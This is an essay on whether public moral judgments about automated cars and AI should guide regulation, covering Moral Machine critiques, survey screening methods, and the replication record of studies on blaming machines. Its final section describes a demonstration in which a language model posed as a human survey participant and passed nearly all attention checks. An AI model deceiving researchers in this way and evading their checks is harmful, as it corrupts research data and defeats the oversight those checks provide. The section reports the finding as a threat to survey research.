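Social status is the critics' favourite example, and they are plainly right about it. Jaques points out that status isn't visible, since some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear expensive suits. Jaques also blames the survey's design, because respondents who had to choose between an executive and a homeless person, and knew nothing else about them, could hardly choose on anything but status.

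The Moral Machine team's own data support this criticism. After judging the dilemmas, 585,531 users adjusted at least one of nine sliders to show how much each feature should count. The software had set the sliders to match users' earlier choices, which favoured people of high status. Even so, the most common final position for status was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the earlier choices revealed a bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on. Excluding status would therefore bring the rule closer to what respondents say they want.

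Age is a harder test, because many users still favoured the young on the sliders, where they could have chosen equality. Anyone who agrees with the German ethics commission that cars must not distinguish between victims by age has to overrule these users, and needs an argument that equal rights require it. Jaques thinks the moral equality of persons is a starting point for any serious moral theory, but people who would save the child first may believe they respect it too. In any case, rights rule out only particular answers, so they give a regulator no reason to ignore what people think about other questions, such as how to divide risk between passengers and cyclists.

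### What people think and what ought to happen

The most general objection is that a survey of people's opinions doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises Hubert Etienne's version. The Moral Machine began as a description of what people believe, but it inspired work on automated decisions that in effect put ethics to a public vote. Visitors gave first reactions without reasoning about them, and Etienne argues that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Harris compares the project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

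"Most respondents would spare the child" doesn't imply "the car should spare the child" without a further premise. One candidate is that majorities tend to be right. The opt-out argument of Bonnefon and colleagues provides another, which lets a regulator take opinion into account without assuming that the public is right, just as a doctor can take into account that a patient won't swallow a certain pill.

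A related dispute is over how far public acceptance can justify a rule. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that dilemmas prompt individuals to make a moral choice when society faces a political one, and that a solution must win broad acceptance. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is sufficient, because a widely accepted rule could still be immoral. On Keeling's view the public has something like a veto, and regulators could at least use surveys to learn when the public might reject a rule.

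The Conversation essay questions whether clicks can add even this much legitimacy. Democratic decisions require people to give one another reasons, and the survey didn't record any. A driver who had killed someone could not justify it by saying that most people would have done the same.

Defenders reply that they offered the results as information for policymakers, not as a verdict. That answers the is-ought objection, but they must then show that the information is accurate. If limiting people to two choices and making the deaths certain distorts their answers, the results may mislead even a policymaker who only wants to know what the public thinks.

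### Blame after harm

Most of these critics were writing about cars that choose victims. In the conference slides *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, Zvolenszky (2025) calls it a major loss that crash dilemmas drew attention away from how people and partly automated cars share responsibility. Studies like the one about Hank and the robocar address that question, and only some of the objections apply to them.

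The objection about probability applies mainly to crash dilemmas. When respondents assign blame for Hank's crash, the pedestrian is already dead, so they have no chances of death to compare. A weaker objection still applies, because respondents know for certain that Hank saw the man and that the software decided not to act, whereas the parties in a real case would dispute both.

Jaques's objection depends on who uses the answers. A juror judges one case, so one case is the right thing to ask about, but a legislature writing a liability rule, like the manufacturer, is deciding for many cases at once. Suppose that, in 100 crashes like Hank's, a more alert driver could have prevented 10 and better software could have prevented 80. Respondents might blame the driver more in each crash, but a rule that made drivers pay for all 100 would leave the manufacturer with little financial reason to fix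 the software.

Rights matter less here because the main finding is a comparison of people with machines. They would matter if respondents blamed a driver more because of the driver's race or religion, and no court could adopt that judgment.

The is-ought objection fully applies, because respondents who blame Hank more than the robocar may be wrong about what Hank deserves. But where juries decide liability, the law already gives ordinary people's judgments authority in individual cases, though it has never given them authority over whom a car should hit.

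## The case for screening them first

Some people accept most of the objections to the Moral Machine but still think the public's answers should count for something. They argue that policymakers should collect public judgments, discard those that rest on error or prejudice, and let the rest influence policy. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) sets out a detailed procedure for doing this.

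CREP adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In reflective equilibrium, a person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. CREP starts from the public's judgments instead, and policymakers do most of the comparing. They look for a policy that the public and most serious ethical theories can support, without trying to settle which theory is right. The steps are roughly these:

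1. Researchers survey large numbers of people about a technology.
2. They screen out answers that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood. They also check that respondents understood the issue, had time to think and represent the whole population.
3. Where they can, they compare what people say with what people do, and correct the survey results.
4. Deliberators compare the remaining judgments with competing ethical theories and drop any that most reasonable theories reject.
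5. Policymakers look for a policy that fits what is left, if possible after citizens' juries have discussed the issue, and submit it to the normal democratic process.

To show why the third step matters, Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. More than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. Part of that gap may come from who chooses to be tested, so comparing survey answers with behaviour also needs some care.

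### Sparing the young, step by step

Savulescu and colleagues try the procedure on Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing the young.

They let it through the screening stage because it held across demographic groups, and because visitors who read descriptions answered much like those who saw only pictures. This screening is lenient because neither check covers people who would never visit the site, and comparing descriptions with pictures doesn't test the effect of the answer options, which made a large difference in Bigman and Gray's study.

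Savulescu and colleagues note that doctors sometimes consider age when allocating organs, and that the quality-adjusted life year, a standard measure in health economics, gives priority to younger people. These health-system practices are weak evidence of what pedestrians or passengers would tolerate from a car.

The next step is to consider what moral theories imply. A utilitarian would save the younger person, who has more future well-being to lose. A contractualist, in Rawls's sense, would choose a rule as if they didn't know which person they would be. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, gives the example of a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old who would each live to about 80. Someone with an equal chance of being either can expect 30 more years under a rule of saving the younger person, 20 under a coin toss and 10 under a rule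 of saving the older. A Kantian who thinks human dignity forbids such trade-offs would disagree, as the German ethics commission did when it prohibited distinctions by age.

Two of the three theories therefore support the preference, but perhaps not in its original form. In a survey about intensive care, respondents favoured the patient who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a policy might also count only large differences in age. For example, it might favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but use a coin toss to decide between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They leave the final answer to further deliberation and research.

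The result also depends on which theories the deliberators consult. Savulescu discusses the view that death is worst for people who have invested heavily in plans they have not yet carried out. This view gives most weight to people in their thirties and forties, whereas Moral Machine visitors put babies first. Savulescu concedes that it isn't clear how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition when they conflict.

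### When the theories disagree

Other preferences are easier to screen. Moral Machine visitors favoured women over men, but none of the three theories gives a reason for this, so Savulescu and colleagues would discard that preference however popular it was. They would keep the preference for saving more people, since utilitarians and contractualists both endorse it and 107 of 109 respondents in the intensive care survey chose to save five lives over one. The other two wanted the coin toss that strict equality seems to require.

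Reasonable people disagree about whether age should matter, and Savulescu and colleagues claim that public attitudes should play a much greater role in such cases than where ethicists agree. No ethical theory is generally accepted, so a policymaker who relies on theory alone has to pick one, and may pick whichever suits them. The theories also rest partly on the intuitions of philosophers, who are few, unusual and susceptible to framing effects themselves. In a democracy, public support for a policy is also some reason to adopt it.

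This is a good reply to Harris, who would leave the public's preferences out altogether. It is less useful to a regulator, because Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no "ready recipe" for a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject, and those are the cases in which they want the public's views to count for more. They suggest giving extra weight to theories that capture those views, but this would count the views twice, once directly and once in choosing the theories that are supposed to check them.

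### The NOAA panel

An American panel once drew up screens of this kind for surveys about damage to nature. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. Fishermen could show how much income they had lost, but people who would never visit the coast also cared about the damage. Economists call what these people lost passive-use value. Nobody buys or sells it, so economists estimate it by contingent valuation, a survey that typically describes a programme to prevent similar damage and asks whether respondents would pay a given sum for it.

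Alaska commissioned such a survey, which put Americans' willingness to pay at about $3 billion. By comparison, one estimate of the recreation lost in Prince William Sound was $4 million. Carson, who led the economic part of the government's damage assessment, writes in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion after seeing the survey results. Exxon also sponsored research that judged the method unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for future spills, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on such surveys.

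Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, answered with a qualified yes. They wanted a random sample, preferably interviewed in person, and a question in the form of a vote on a ballot measure with a stated cost. Interviewers should remind respondents that the money would no longer be available for other things. In doubtful cases, designers should choose whichever option produces the lower figure. The burden of proof lay with the survey's designers, and the panel would call a survey unreliable if it had any of these faults:

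- Many people refused to take part or to answer the main question.
- Respondents did not understand the task.
- They did not believe what the survey told them about nature's recovery.
- They did not explain their votes by reference to the programme's cost or value.
- Their answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage.

A survey that met the guidelines could be "the starting point of a judicial process", in which judges and juries would weigh it with other evidence.

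The requirement about size, called the scope test, caused the most trouble. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, describe a larger amount of the same good to one group than to the other, and compare how much each would pay. In one well-known study, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Arrow and colleagues reasoned that because there was no true value to check the answers against, the answers should at least be consistent with each other.

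### What happened to the scope test

The bird study turned out to be a poor example. Its designers told respondents that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and that 200,000 were "about 2%", so the losses may have sounded much the same. When another economist, Michael Hanemann, repeated the study with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger one. Carson found 30 comparisons in which answers varied with scope. In two large in-person surveys, in the United States and Australia, respondents valued the bigger programme almost twice as highly as the smaller.

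Critics then asked whether the responses were large enough. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, concluded that it was impossible to tell for the vast majority of studies, and that only three allowed an assessment. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, reports that by their count only a little more than a third of studies passed even the statistical test. Whitehead, an economist on the other side of the dispute, considers the count superficial. It lists one of his papers as a pass, but his original draft had included analyses in which the effect was not significant. A referee called those analyses "nonsense", and the journal published only a version that passed, so a tally like this partly reflects what journals publish.

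Economists have since tried to measure the response with a scope elasticity, the percentage change in willingness to pay for each 1% change in the size of the good. Some accept any elasticity reliably above zero, while others have proposed minimums of 0.2 or 0.5. If the elasticity is constant, people would pay 15% more for twice as much of the good at 0.2, and 41% more at 0.5. For a hundred times as many birds, they would pay 2.5 times as much at 0.2 and ten times at 0.5.

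Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, found a related problem when they surveyed people about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. Respondents would pay an average of 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one, but no other pair of sizes differed significantly. The results improved when the researchers excluded some respondents based on their answers to follow-up questions and accounted for how likely people thought the prevention programme was to work. These adjustments are sensible, but they show that whether a survey passes a scope test can depend on choices analysts make after they have the data.

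After two decades of such work, the economist Jerry Hausman (2012) still argued in *Contingent Valuation* that respondents often invent their answers on the spot, and that the surveys should have "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers fix their long-standing problems. That is too harsh on the surveys in which people offered almost twice as much for the larger programme, but those results show only that respondents noticed the size of the good. A court awarding $3 billion would need to know more. NOAA didn't resolve the matter either. Copple (1995), in *NOAA's Latest Attempts at Natural Resource Damages Regulation*, concluded that the agency's proposed rules had avoided choosing a valuation technique.

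### Which tests suit blame

Blame vignettes are like these surveys in that nobody can look up the right answer. Some of the panel's tests apply to the vignettes with little change, while others depend on respondents imagining that they will pay.

| NOAA panel's test | Use for a blame vignette |
|---|---|
| Random sample, few refusals | Applies unchanged |
| Respondents understand and believe the scenario | Applies; they might doubt, for example, that the robocar "decided" anything |
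| Respondents explain their answers | Applies; researchers can check the reasons against the facts of the case |
| Answers respond to the size of the good | Applies only with a substitute for size |
| Reminders about budgets and alternatives | Doesn't apply, because nobody is asked to pay |
| In doubt, choose the lower figure | Doesn't apply; a smaller share for the driver means a larger one for the manufacturer |

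The scope test works for willingness to pay because almost everyone agrees that more of a good thing is worth at least a little more. The number of deaths is a poor equivalent for blame, because people reasonably disagree about whether a driver deserves more blame when the same mistake kills two people instead of one. A better substitute is something both sides in a lawsuit would accept as relevant, such as the driver's chance to prevent the crash. Researchers could tell half the respondents that Hank had four seconds to swerve, and the other half that he had half a second. If both groups blamed him equally, a court would have good reason to ignore the ratings. If they didn't, it would still be unclear how big the difference ought to be, and the argument about elasticities would start again.

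Arrow and colleagues also wanted the government to value a few standard oil spills that later respondents could use for comparison, because market researchers had found surveys better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. This approach would transfer well to blame research. Researchers could choose accidents that courts have already decided and ask respondents whether the robocar's maker is more or less at fault than the defendant in a familiar case.

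Even the ballot format might work for deployment norms. Respondents could vote on whether to allow software that overrides drivers, after learning what it would cost and how many deaths it would probably cause and prevent.

### Who does the screening

In CREP, the public supplies the preferences, but policymakers and experts mostly decide which ones survive. Savulescu and colleagues want these screeners to represent the public and set their own intuitions aside, but their examples show how hard that is. Respondents in one of their surveys consistently put non-disabled patients ahead of disabled ones, even when the disability was mild. Screeners could remove this preference before deliberation as a prejudice if they regard disability as a mere difference, or pass it on as a value to weigh if they regard it as a disadvantage. Screeners could likewise treat the preference for letting a car stay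 on course as a bias towards the status quo or as respect for the rule against sacrificing bystanders. In both cases, they need a moral view to decide what counts as an error.

Screeners could discard almost any result they disliked, often without bad faith. Suppose they face five choices, such as which respondents to exclude and which theories to consult, each with two defensible options. That makes 32 versions of the screen, and someone who tried them all would have a fair chance of finding one that gave the answer they wanted.

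In the dispute over oil spills, people on both sides had an interest in the answer. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* lists Hausman and Desvousges among the critics who testified to the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Whitehead reports that BP funded criticism by Desvousges, Mathews and Train after its 2010 spill. Whitehead consulted for the state of Florida over that spill, and Carson has worked for governments on damage claims for decades. These ties suggest that a regulator shouldn't let one side choose the tests, though they don't show that any of these people was wrong.

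The panel's remedy was for both sides of a lawsuit to approve a survey's critical features in advance and settle disagreements through arbitration or experiments. A regulator could copy this for a blame study by having carmakers and victims' groups agree on the vignette, the exclusions and the pass mark before anyone collects data. That would make it much harder to discard a result for being inconvenient, though the groups would still have to work out what the pass mark should be.

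Strict screening would have another drawback even if the screeners were perfectly fair. Arrow and colleagues warned that the respondents left after refusals and exclusions might be "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts". Their answers might be better but would no longer represent the general public's views.

### Panels that deliberate

A deliberative panel is designed to turn a small group of ordinary people into quasi-experts. Its members can ask whether Hank really saw the pedestrian, hear from an engineer what the software could detect, or object that the question leaves out the best option. If one member gives an odd answer, the others can ask why, whereas someone screening survey responses can only guess. Savulescu and colleagues include citizens' juries in CREP partly for this reason.

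Deliberation can change answers a great deal. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas invited random samples of their customers to spend a weekend learning about and discussing where their power should come from. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about 52% to about 84%. Most customers had probably thought little about the subject beforehand, so new information may explain much of the change. Social pressure may also have contributed, because customers answered after a weekend among neighbours, and the NOAA panel had worried that people exaggerate their public spirit even to a single interviewer.

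Discussion doesn't always make answers more moderate or more accurate. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had about 3,000 people judge injury cases alone and then discuss them in roughly 500 mock juries. The juries usually awarded more in punitive damages than their median member had favoured beforehand. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had started with. The participants had no expert briefing, so the experiment is a better guide to the effects of argument alone than to how a well-run panel would behave. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that discussion will cancel out individual errors about blame.

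Panels also don't fully solve the problem of who does the screening, because whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts can influence the result. This matters when the organiser has a stake in the outcome, as AI companies do when they run panels about their own systems. And panels are small. If 24 randomly chosen people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and members who have talked to each other are not independent observations. It would take many panels to measure whether replacing a driver with software lowers blame by 10 points, but a survey experiment can measure this at low cost.

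A survey is better for measuring how one feature of a case affects people's reactions, but a panel is usually better for choosing a rule, since its members can examine the consequences and give reasons that others can check. A regulator could combine the two by asking a panel to write the screens for a survey. Before seeing any results, the panel would decide which facts should affect blame, which should not, and what would count as failing a screen.

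## Do findings about blaming machines replicate?

Screening survey answers for error or prejudice only makes sense if the pattern in them is real, which researchers can check by running the study again. They have done this for a few claims about blaming machines. Some results have replicated several times, usually with smaller effects. Others seem to contradict each other, often because the researchers compared the machine with different people.

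A direct replication uses the same materials with new participants, so it tests whether the first result was a fluke. A conceptual replication changes the materials, so a failure could mean either that the first result was a fluke or that the effect depends on what changed. It also matters who runs the replication, because the original team knows how to run its own experiment correctly but also decides which of its studies to publish.

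### The robot that lets four miners die

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, gave respondents a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A repairman notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. He can switch the train to a side rail, which will save the four but kill a miner who is working there. In other versions, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" takes the repairman's place. Respondents learned what he or it decided and rated the blame from 0 to 100. The two experiments had 316 participants between them, and in the second the average ratings were:

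| | Blame for switching the train | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 60 | 12 |
| Robot | 40 | 29 |

Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a robot 17 points more than a human repairman for doing nothing and 20 points less for switching the train. People also expected the robot, more than the repairman, to make the sacrifice. Most of these findings have not replicated. In later studies by the same group, people blamed humans and robots about equally for switching the train, and Americans held both to much the same norms. Only the extra blame for a robot that does nothing has replicated repeatedly.

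*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) replicated the American finding in Japan. Professional translators put the story into Japanese and back into English so that the researchers could compare the two English texts. Japanese respondents gave the robot 30 points of blame for doing nothing and the repairman 22, a standardised effect size of 0.30. For switching the train, they gave the robot 36 and the repairman 38. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found the American pattern, but it differed from the original American study in several ways, so it is weak evidence that the effect is absent in Japan.

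Komatsu and colleagues then ran a new version in both countries at once. This time the repairman or robot could stop the train by opening a chute, which would drop one worker to his death. Among the 1,134 people analyzed, the robot got 24 points of blame for doing nothing and the human got 14, an effect size of 0.36. The effect was 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States. The American result was not statistically significant on its own, even though the effect was first reported in Americans. The researchers partly attribute this to the smaller American sample, and they point to two earlier datasets using the chute story that gave effects of 0.42 and 0.43.

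The researchers also excluded from these averages respondents who rejected the robot as a target of blame, for instance because it only follows its program. In the chute experiment, they excluded 151 of the 703 people who read about a robot, or 21%. Nobody who read about a human could be excluded for this reason, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable in the way random assignment made them. People who think it makes no sense to blame a robot probably give it very little blame. If the same share was excluded from the version in which the robot does nothing, and all of them had rated its blame at zero, including them would lower the robot's average from 24 to 19 and shrink the gap from 9 points to 4.

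That is the most extreme case. The exclusion is reasonable for a psychologist studying how people judge a robot they regard as a moral agent, but a regulator who wants to know how the public would react also needs to count the fifth who were excluded.

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues have since reported 13 studies with 7,670 participants in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025). They conclude that the extra blame for inaction is robust and that norms for humans and robots are broadly similar. This is the closest thing to a pooled answer and much better evidence than the two small experiments from 2015, but it comes from the team that made the original claim.

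### Why the effect comes and goes

Malle's explanation is that people can imagine how hard the decision is for the repairman, so they partly excuse him for not acting, but they don't imagine the robot finding it hard. He describes a test of this idea in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, the slides for a talk given before the series came out. When the story said that the robot "struggles with the difficult decision", the effect fell from about 0.60 to 0.25. The 2025 paper, however, describes the evidence for the explanation as mixed.

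If the explanation is right, the effect should disappear or reverse when the human has no good excuse. The same slides describe such a case, in which commanders have approved a military drone strike on two suicide bombers and a child is playing nearby. Respondents blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, with effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.58 in two studies. They blamed an autonomous drone or an AI system about equally for either choice. Malle suggests that a pilot who launches can point to the approval of superiors, while a pilot who cancels is going against them. On this account, people are lenient toward a human who holds back only when they find that choice understandable.

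The effect also disappeared in a variant of the mine story. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle changed the text so that hitting the single miner slows the train, which makes his death the means of saving the others instead of a side effect. The 199 respondents gave more blame for switching the train (42 points) than for doing nothing (22), and it made no detectable difference whether they were judging a human or a robot.

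The null result could mean that the effect depends on the structure of the dilemma, which Scheutz and Malle think is likely. They also mention a more mundane possibility, that the new text includes more about people being saved. But the study was too small for the null result to show much by itself. With about 50 people reading each version, it would miss a true effect of 0.36 more than half the time.

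The asymmetry also depends on how the robot is drawn. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found it for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one.

### What other teams have found

Independent tests support parts of the claim. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 195 Chinese students a standard trolley case with either a railway worker or an AI program at the switch. The students gave the AI 44 points of blame and the worker 32. The AI received more blame whether or not the trolley changed tracks, so the result supports the claim that people blame a machine more for doing nothing, but not that the extra blame is specific to inaction. In a second experiment, about whether to push someone off a footbridge, there was no detectable difference in blame between the human and the AI.

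A similar pattern appears in hospital dilemmas. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 people for *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Respondents approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support, and also when the doctor carried out active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection at the patient's request.

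These disappearances are more informative than the one in the mine case because Laakasuo and colleagues included both withdrawing and continuing life support in the same experiments, so respondents came from the same population and answered the same questions. An effect that appears in one arm of a large experiment but not in another probably depends on the case, whereas nobody can tell why an effect appears in one team's small study but not in another's.

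The wider claim that people want robots to save the greatest number has held up less well. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people, about a rescue after an accident. Respondents judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving the two people who had caused the accident. They were more permissive towards human rescuers, and *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* notes that respondents accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

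The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim. In trolley cases where the death is a side effect, people who are willing to blame a robot at all tend to blame it somewhat more for doing nothing than they blame a human. There is little evidence of the same pattern in emergencies with a different structure.

### Drivers and their automated cars

Awad and Levine found that people blame a human driver more than an automated car when both make mistakes. When only one of them made a mistake, respondents blamed that one, whether human or machine. The car was blamed less for its mistake only when the driver had also made one. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the study on a representative sample, which is a direct replication but not an independent one.

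A year later, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) seemed to find the opposite in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. They described mistakes by an automated car or a human driver in situations of varying difficulty. People took difficulty into account for both, but blamed the automated car more even in situations that are harder for a machine than for a person.

The two studies share an author, and their results are compatible. Awad and Levine asked how people divide blame between two drivers in one car. Franklin and colleagues asked how people judge one driver compared with another driver in a different car. With some invented ratings, both findings can hold at once:

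| | Human driver | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Each drives alone and makes the same mistake | 50 | 60 |
| They share a car and both make a mistake | 55 | 40 |

On its own, the top row suggests that people judge machines harshly, while the bottom row suggests that they judge them leniently. The top row is relevant to manufacturers of fully driverless cars, and the bottom row to manufacturers whose cars still require the driver to pay attention.

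Much of the other disagreement in driving studies looks similar. Li and colleagues (2016) found that people blamed an automated car more than an ordinary car for an accident, but less than they blamed the ordinary car's driver. That result could be reported as more blame for the machine or less, depending on the comparison. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. It cites another in which people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it, blamed the designers as well as the software, and thought the victims deserved more compensation. The direction of such a result could easily depend on whether blaming the designers counts as blaming the machine.

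Independent researchers have mostly supported Awad and Levine's findings on shared control. Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked about a car whose automation fails, so that the driver must take over at once. Respondents recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. This conceptual replication is in one way more worrying than the original result, because these drivers had much less chance of avoiding the crash than Hank, who saw the pedestrian and had an empty lane beside him.

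In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, Bonnefon summarises Arnestad and colleagues (2024) as finding that people want human drivers to be able to take back control, but blame the machine less after a crash if that option existed, even when nobody could have taken over in time. A manual mode that is useless in an emergency may therefore protect the manufacturer's reputation.

A study by Longin and colleagues suggests that people don't always blame the driver alone. Drewlo's *Who's to Blame?* reports their finding that people treat even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its human user, although they also regard it as a tool. This fits the other results, because a machine can share responsibility and still bear less of it than the human.

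The finding about shared control is better supported than the one about robots in mines, because separate teams using different vignettes have reached much the same conclusion. It also resembles a Florida jury's 2025 verdict, which put most of the fault for a fatal crash on the driver of a Tesla and the rest on the company. These studies don't provide a reliable estimate of how much blame moves from the car to the driver, because they differ in how the automation fails, what the driver could have done and who else respondents could blame.

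### Less blame, equal blame or more

Researchers studying the broader question of whether people blame an AI system less than a human for the same act have reported less blame, more blame and equal blame.

Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors across moral foundations*, found more leniency towards machines. They took 18 stories about people breaking moral rules, such as those against harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and replaced the people with robots, chatbots and other AI systems. Respondents more often said that the machine had done nothing wrong, or that it had broken a different kind of rule. This may be less because people are lenient towards machines than because the act is different when a machine does it. For example, speaking badly of one's own family is disloyal, but it isn't clear that a chatbot has a family.

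Other teams found no clear difference in how people blame humans and machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which a human, an organisation or an AI-driven robot knowingly risks causing serious harm. Ratings of blame and wrongness were fairly similar for all three. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, reached the same conclusion in three studies with 628 people. Their respondents blamed those who broke a norm more than those who followed it, whether the agent was a human or a machine.

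Stuart and Kneer's finding of no difference between humans and robots needs some caution, however. They tested six versions of their story, pairing each of three kinds of agent with a neutral or a bad outcome. If about 85 people read each version, a comparison between two versions is uncertain by about 0.3 standard deviations either way, which is roughly the size of the effect Komatsu and colleagues found. The study can therefore rule out a large difference, but not one of the size other researchers are debating.

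In Zhang and colleagues' trolley experiment, participants blamed machines more than humans. A 2026 experiment tested how people divide blame between an AI system and the person it works for. Its 50 participants gave an average of 78 points to an AI system that had chosen harmful means and 45 points to its user. Because the user had not done what the AI did, this result does not show that people blame machines more than humans for the same act. The sample is also very small for a claim that a legislature might want to use.

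In *Attributions of morality and mind to artificial intelligence after real-world moral violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) also studied how respondents judged the people around the machine. They used seven events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge mostly picked light-skinned winners. When the story included the violation, respondents rated the AI's conduct as more wrong, but not that of the organisation, the programmers or the users. Even then, only 43.5% were sure that a moral violation had occurred. No respondents read about a human who acted the same way, so the study can't show whether people judge machines more harshly than humans.

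For law, it is often more useful to compare people who acted through a machine with people who acted without one. Kneer and Christen (2024) tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* with the case of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Respondents in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Meier and colleagues found something similar in their last study, where more blame for one party was associated with less blame for the other.

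This doesn't fit neatly with the driving studies, in which the human keeps most of the blame. The most likely reason, though this is a guess, is that the driver is in the car and seems to have had the last chance to act, whereas a commander who deployed a weapon earlier does not. An experiment could test this by varying only how recently the human could have intervened.

Most people will blame a machine if a researcher asks them to, and this more basic finding has held up best. About a third of Malle's American respondents refused to treat the repair robot as a moral agent, compared with 16% and 19% in the two Japanese samples. In the drone studies, 28% refused for an AI system and 49% for an autonomous drone. Refusal rates vary a lot, but in every case at least half of the respondents accepted the question. Researchers can change respondents' answers by changing how they describe the machine.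 *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports a reversal after the researchers removed language about the robot's mind and clarified the question.

### A base rate from experimental philosophy

Experimental philosophers, who use the same sort of short hypothetical cases, have tested whether their own findings replicate. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova and colleagues (2018) organised 20 research teams in eight countries to repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the results replicated. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated about 100 psychology studies in 2015, 36% of its attempts produced a statistically significant result.

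This supports vignettes as a method. When one group of readers responds to a change in a morally relevant detail of a story, another group will usually respond in the same way. These studies are also cheap, so researchers can afford decent samples and repeat a study before publishing it.

The 70% figure is still only a rough guide to studies of machines. The sampled studies appeared before most research on blaming AI began. The project also repeated studies with their original materials, while researchers on machine blame have mostly written new stories. Studies could replicate at a high rate with their original stories even if few of their findings held in new ones. Regulators nearly always need findings that hold in new situations, because no real accident will match the mine scenario.

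Even at 70%, the chance that every finding replicates falls quickly when a policy rests on several. If a regulator's argument needs three independent findings, each with a 70% chance of replicating, the chance that all three replicate is about 34%.

Replications run years later are also hard to interpret. In 2015, few respondents had used anything like the robot they were judging. If a repeat in 2026 gives a different answer, the first study may have been wrong, or people may have changed their minds about machines. Regulators have reason to use recent data in either case, but only the first explanation casts doubt on the original finding.

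Taken together, the evidence allows a regulator to rely on some claims for direction and on almost none for size:

| Claim | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Most people will assign some blame to a machine | Yes | Only roughly; between half and five-sixths in the studies by Malle's group |
| When a driver and an automated car both fail, people blame the driver more | Yes, where the driver could in theory take over | No |
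| People blame a robot more than a human for not sacrificing one to save several | Only in cases close to the original | No; estimates run from 0.24 to about 0.60 |
| People blame AI less, or more, than a human for the same act | No | No |

An agency could reasonably use the second row to decide whether to warn drivers that the public may hold them responsible when automation fails. It could not use the row to set the driver's share of the damages at, say, 60%, because that would require several studies of the same situation with similar estimates, which researchers have not yet produced.

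### Respondents who may not be people

Most of these studies recruited participants online, through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Sean Westwood's *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) showed that a language model can now easily pass as a human participant. Westwood built an automated respondent that keeps up a consistent persona, remembers its earlier answers and adapts its writing to the persona's level of education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents to produce, while the usual payment is well over a dollar.

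Westwood showed that this can be done but did not measure how often people do it. Participants have a clear incentive, though, and the usual defences are weak. In their first experiment, for example, Komatsu and colleagues dropped 45 of their 548 Japanese recruits because their written explanations were missing, irrelevant or meaningless. That was a sensible check at the time, but a language model would pass it, probably with a better explanation than a tired person earning 50 cents would write.

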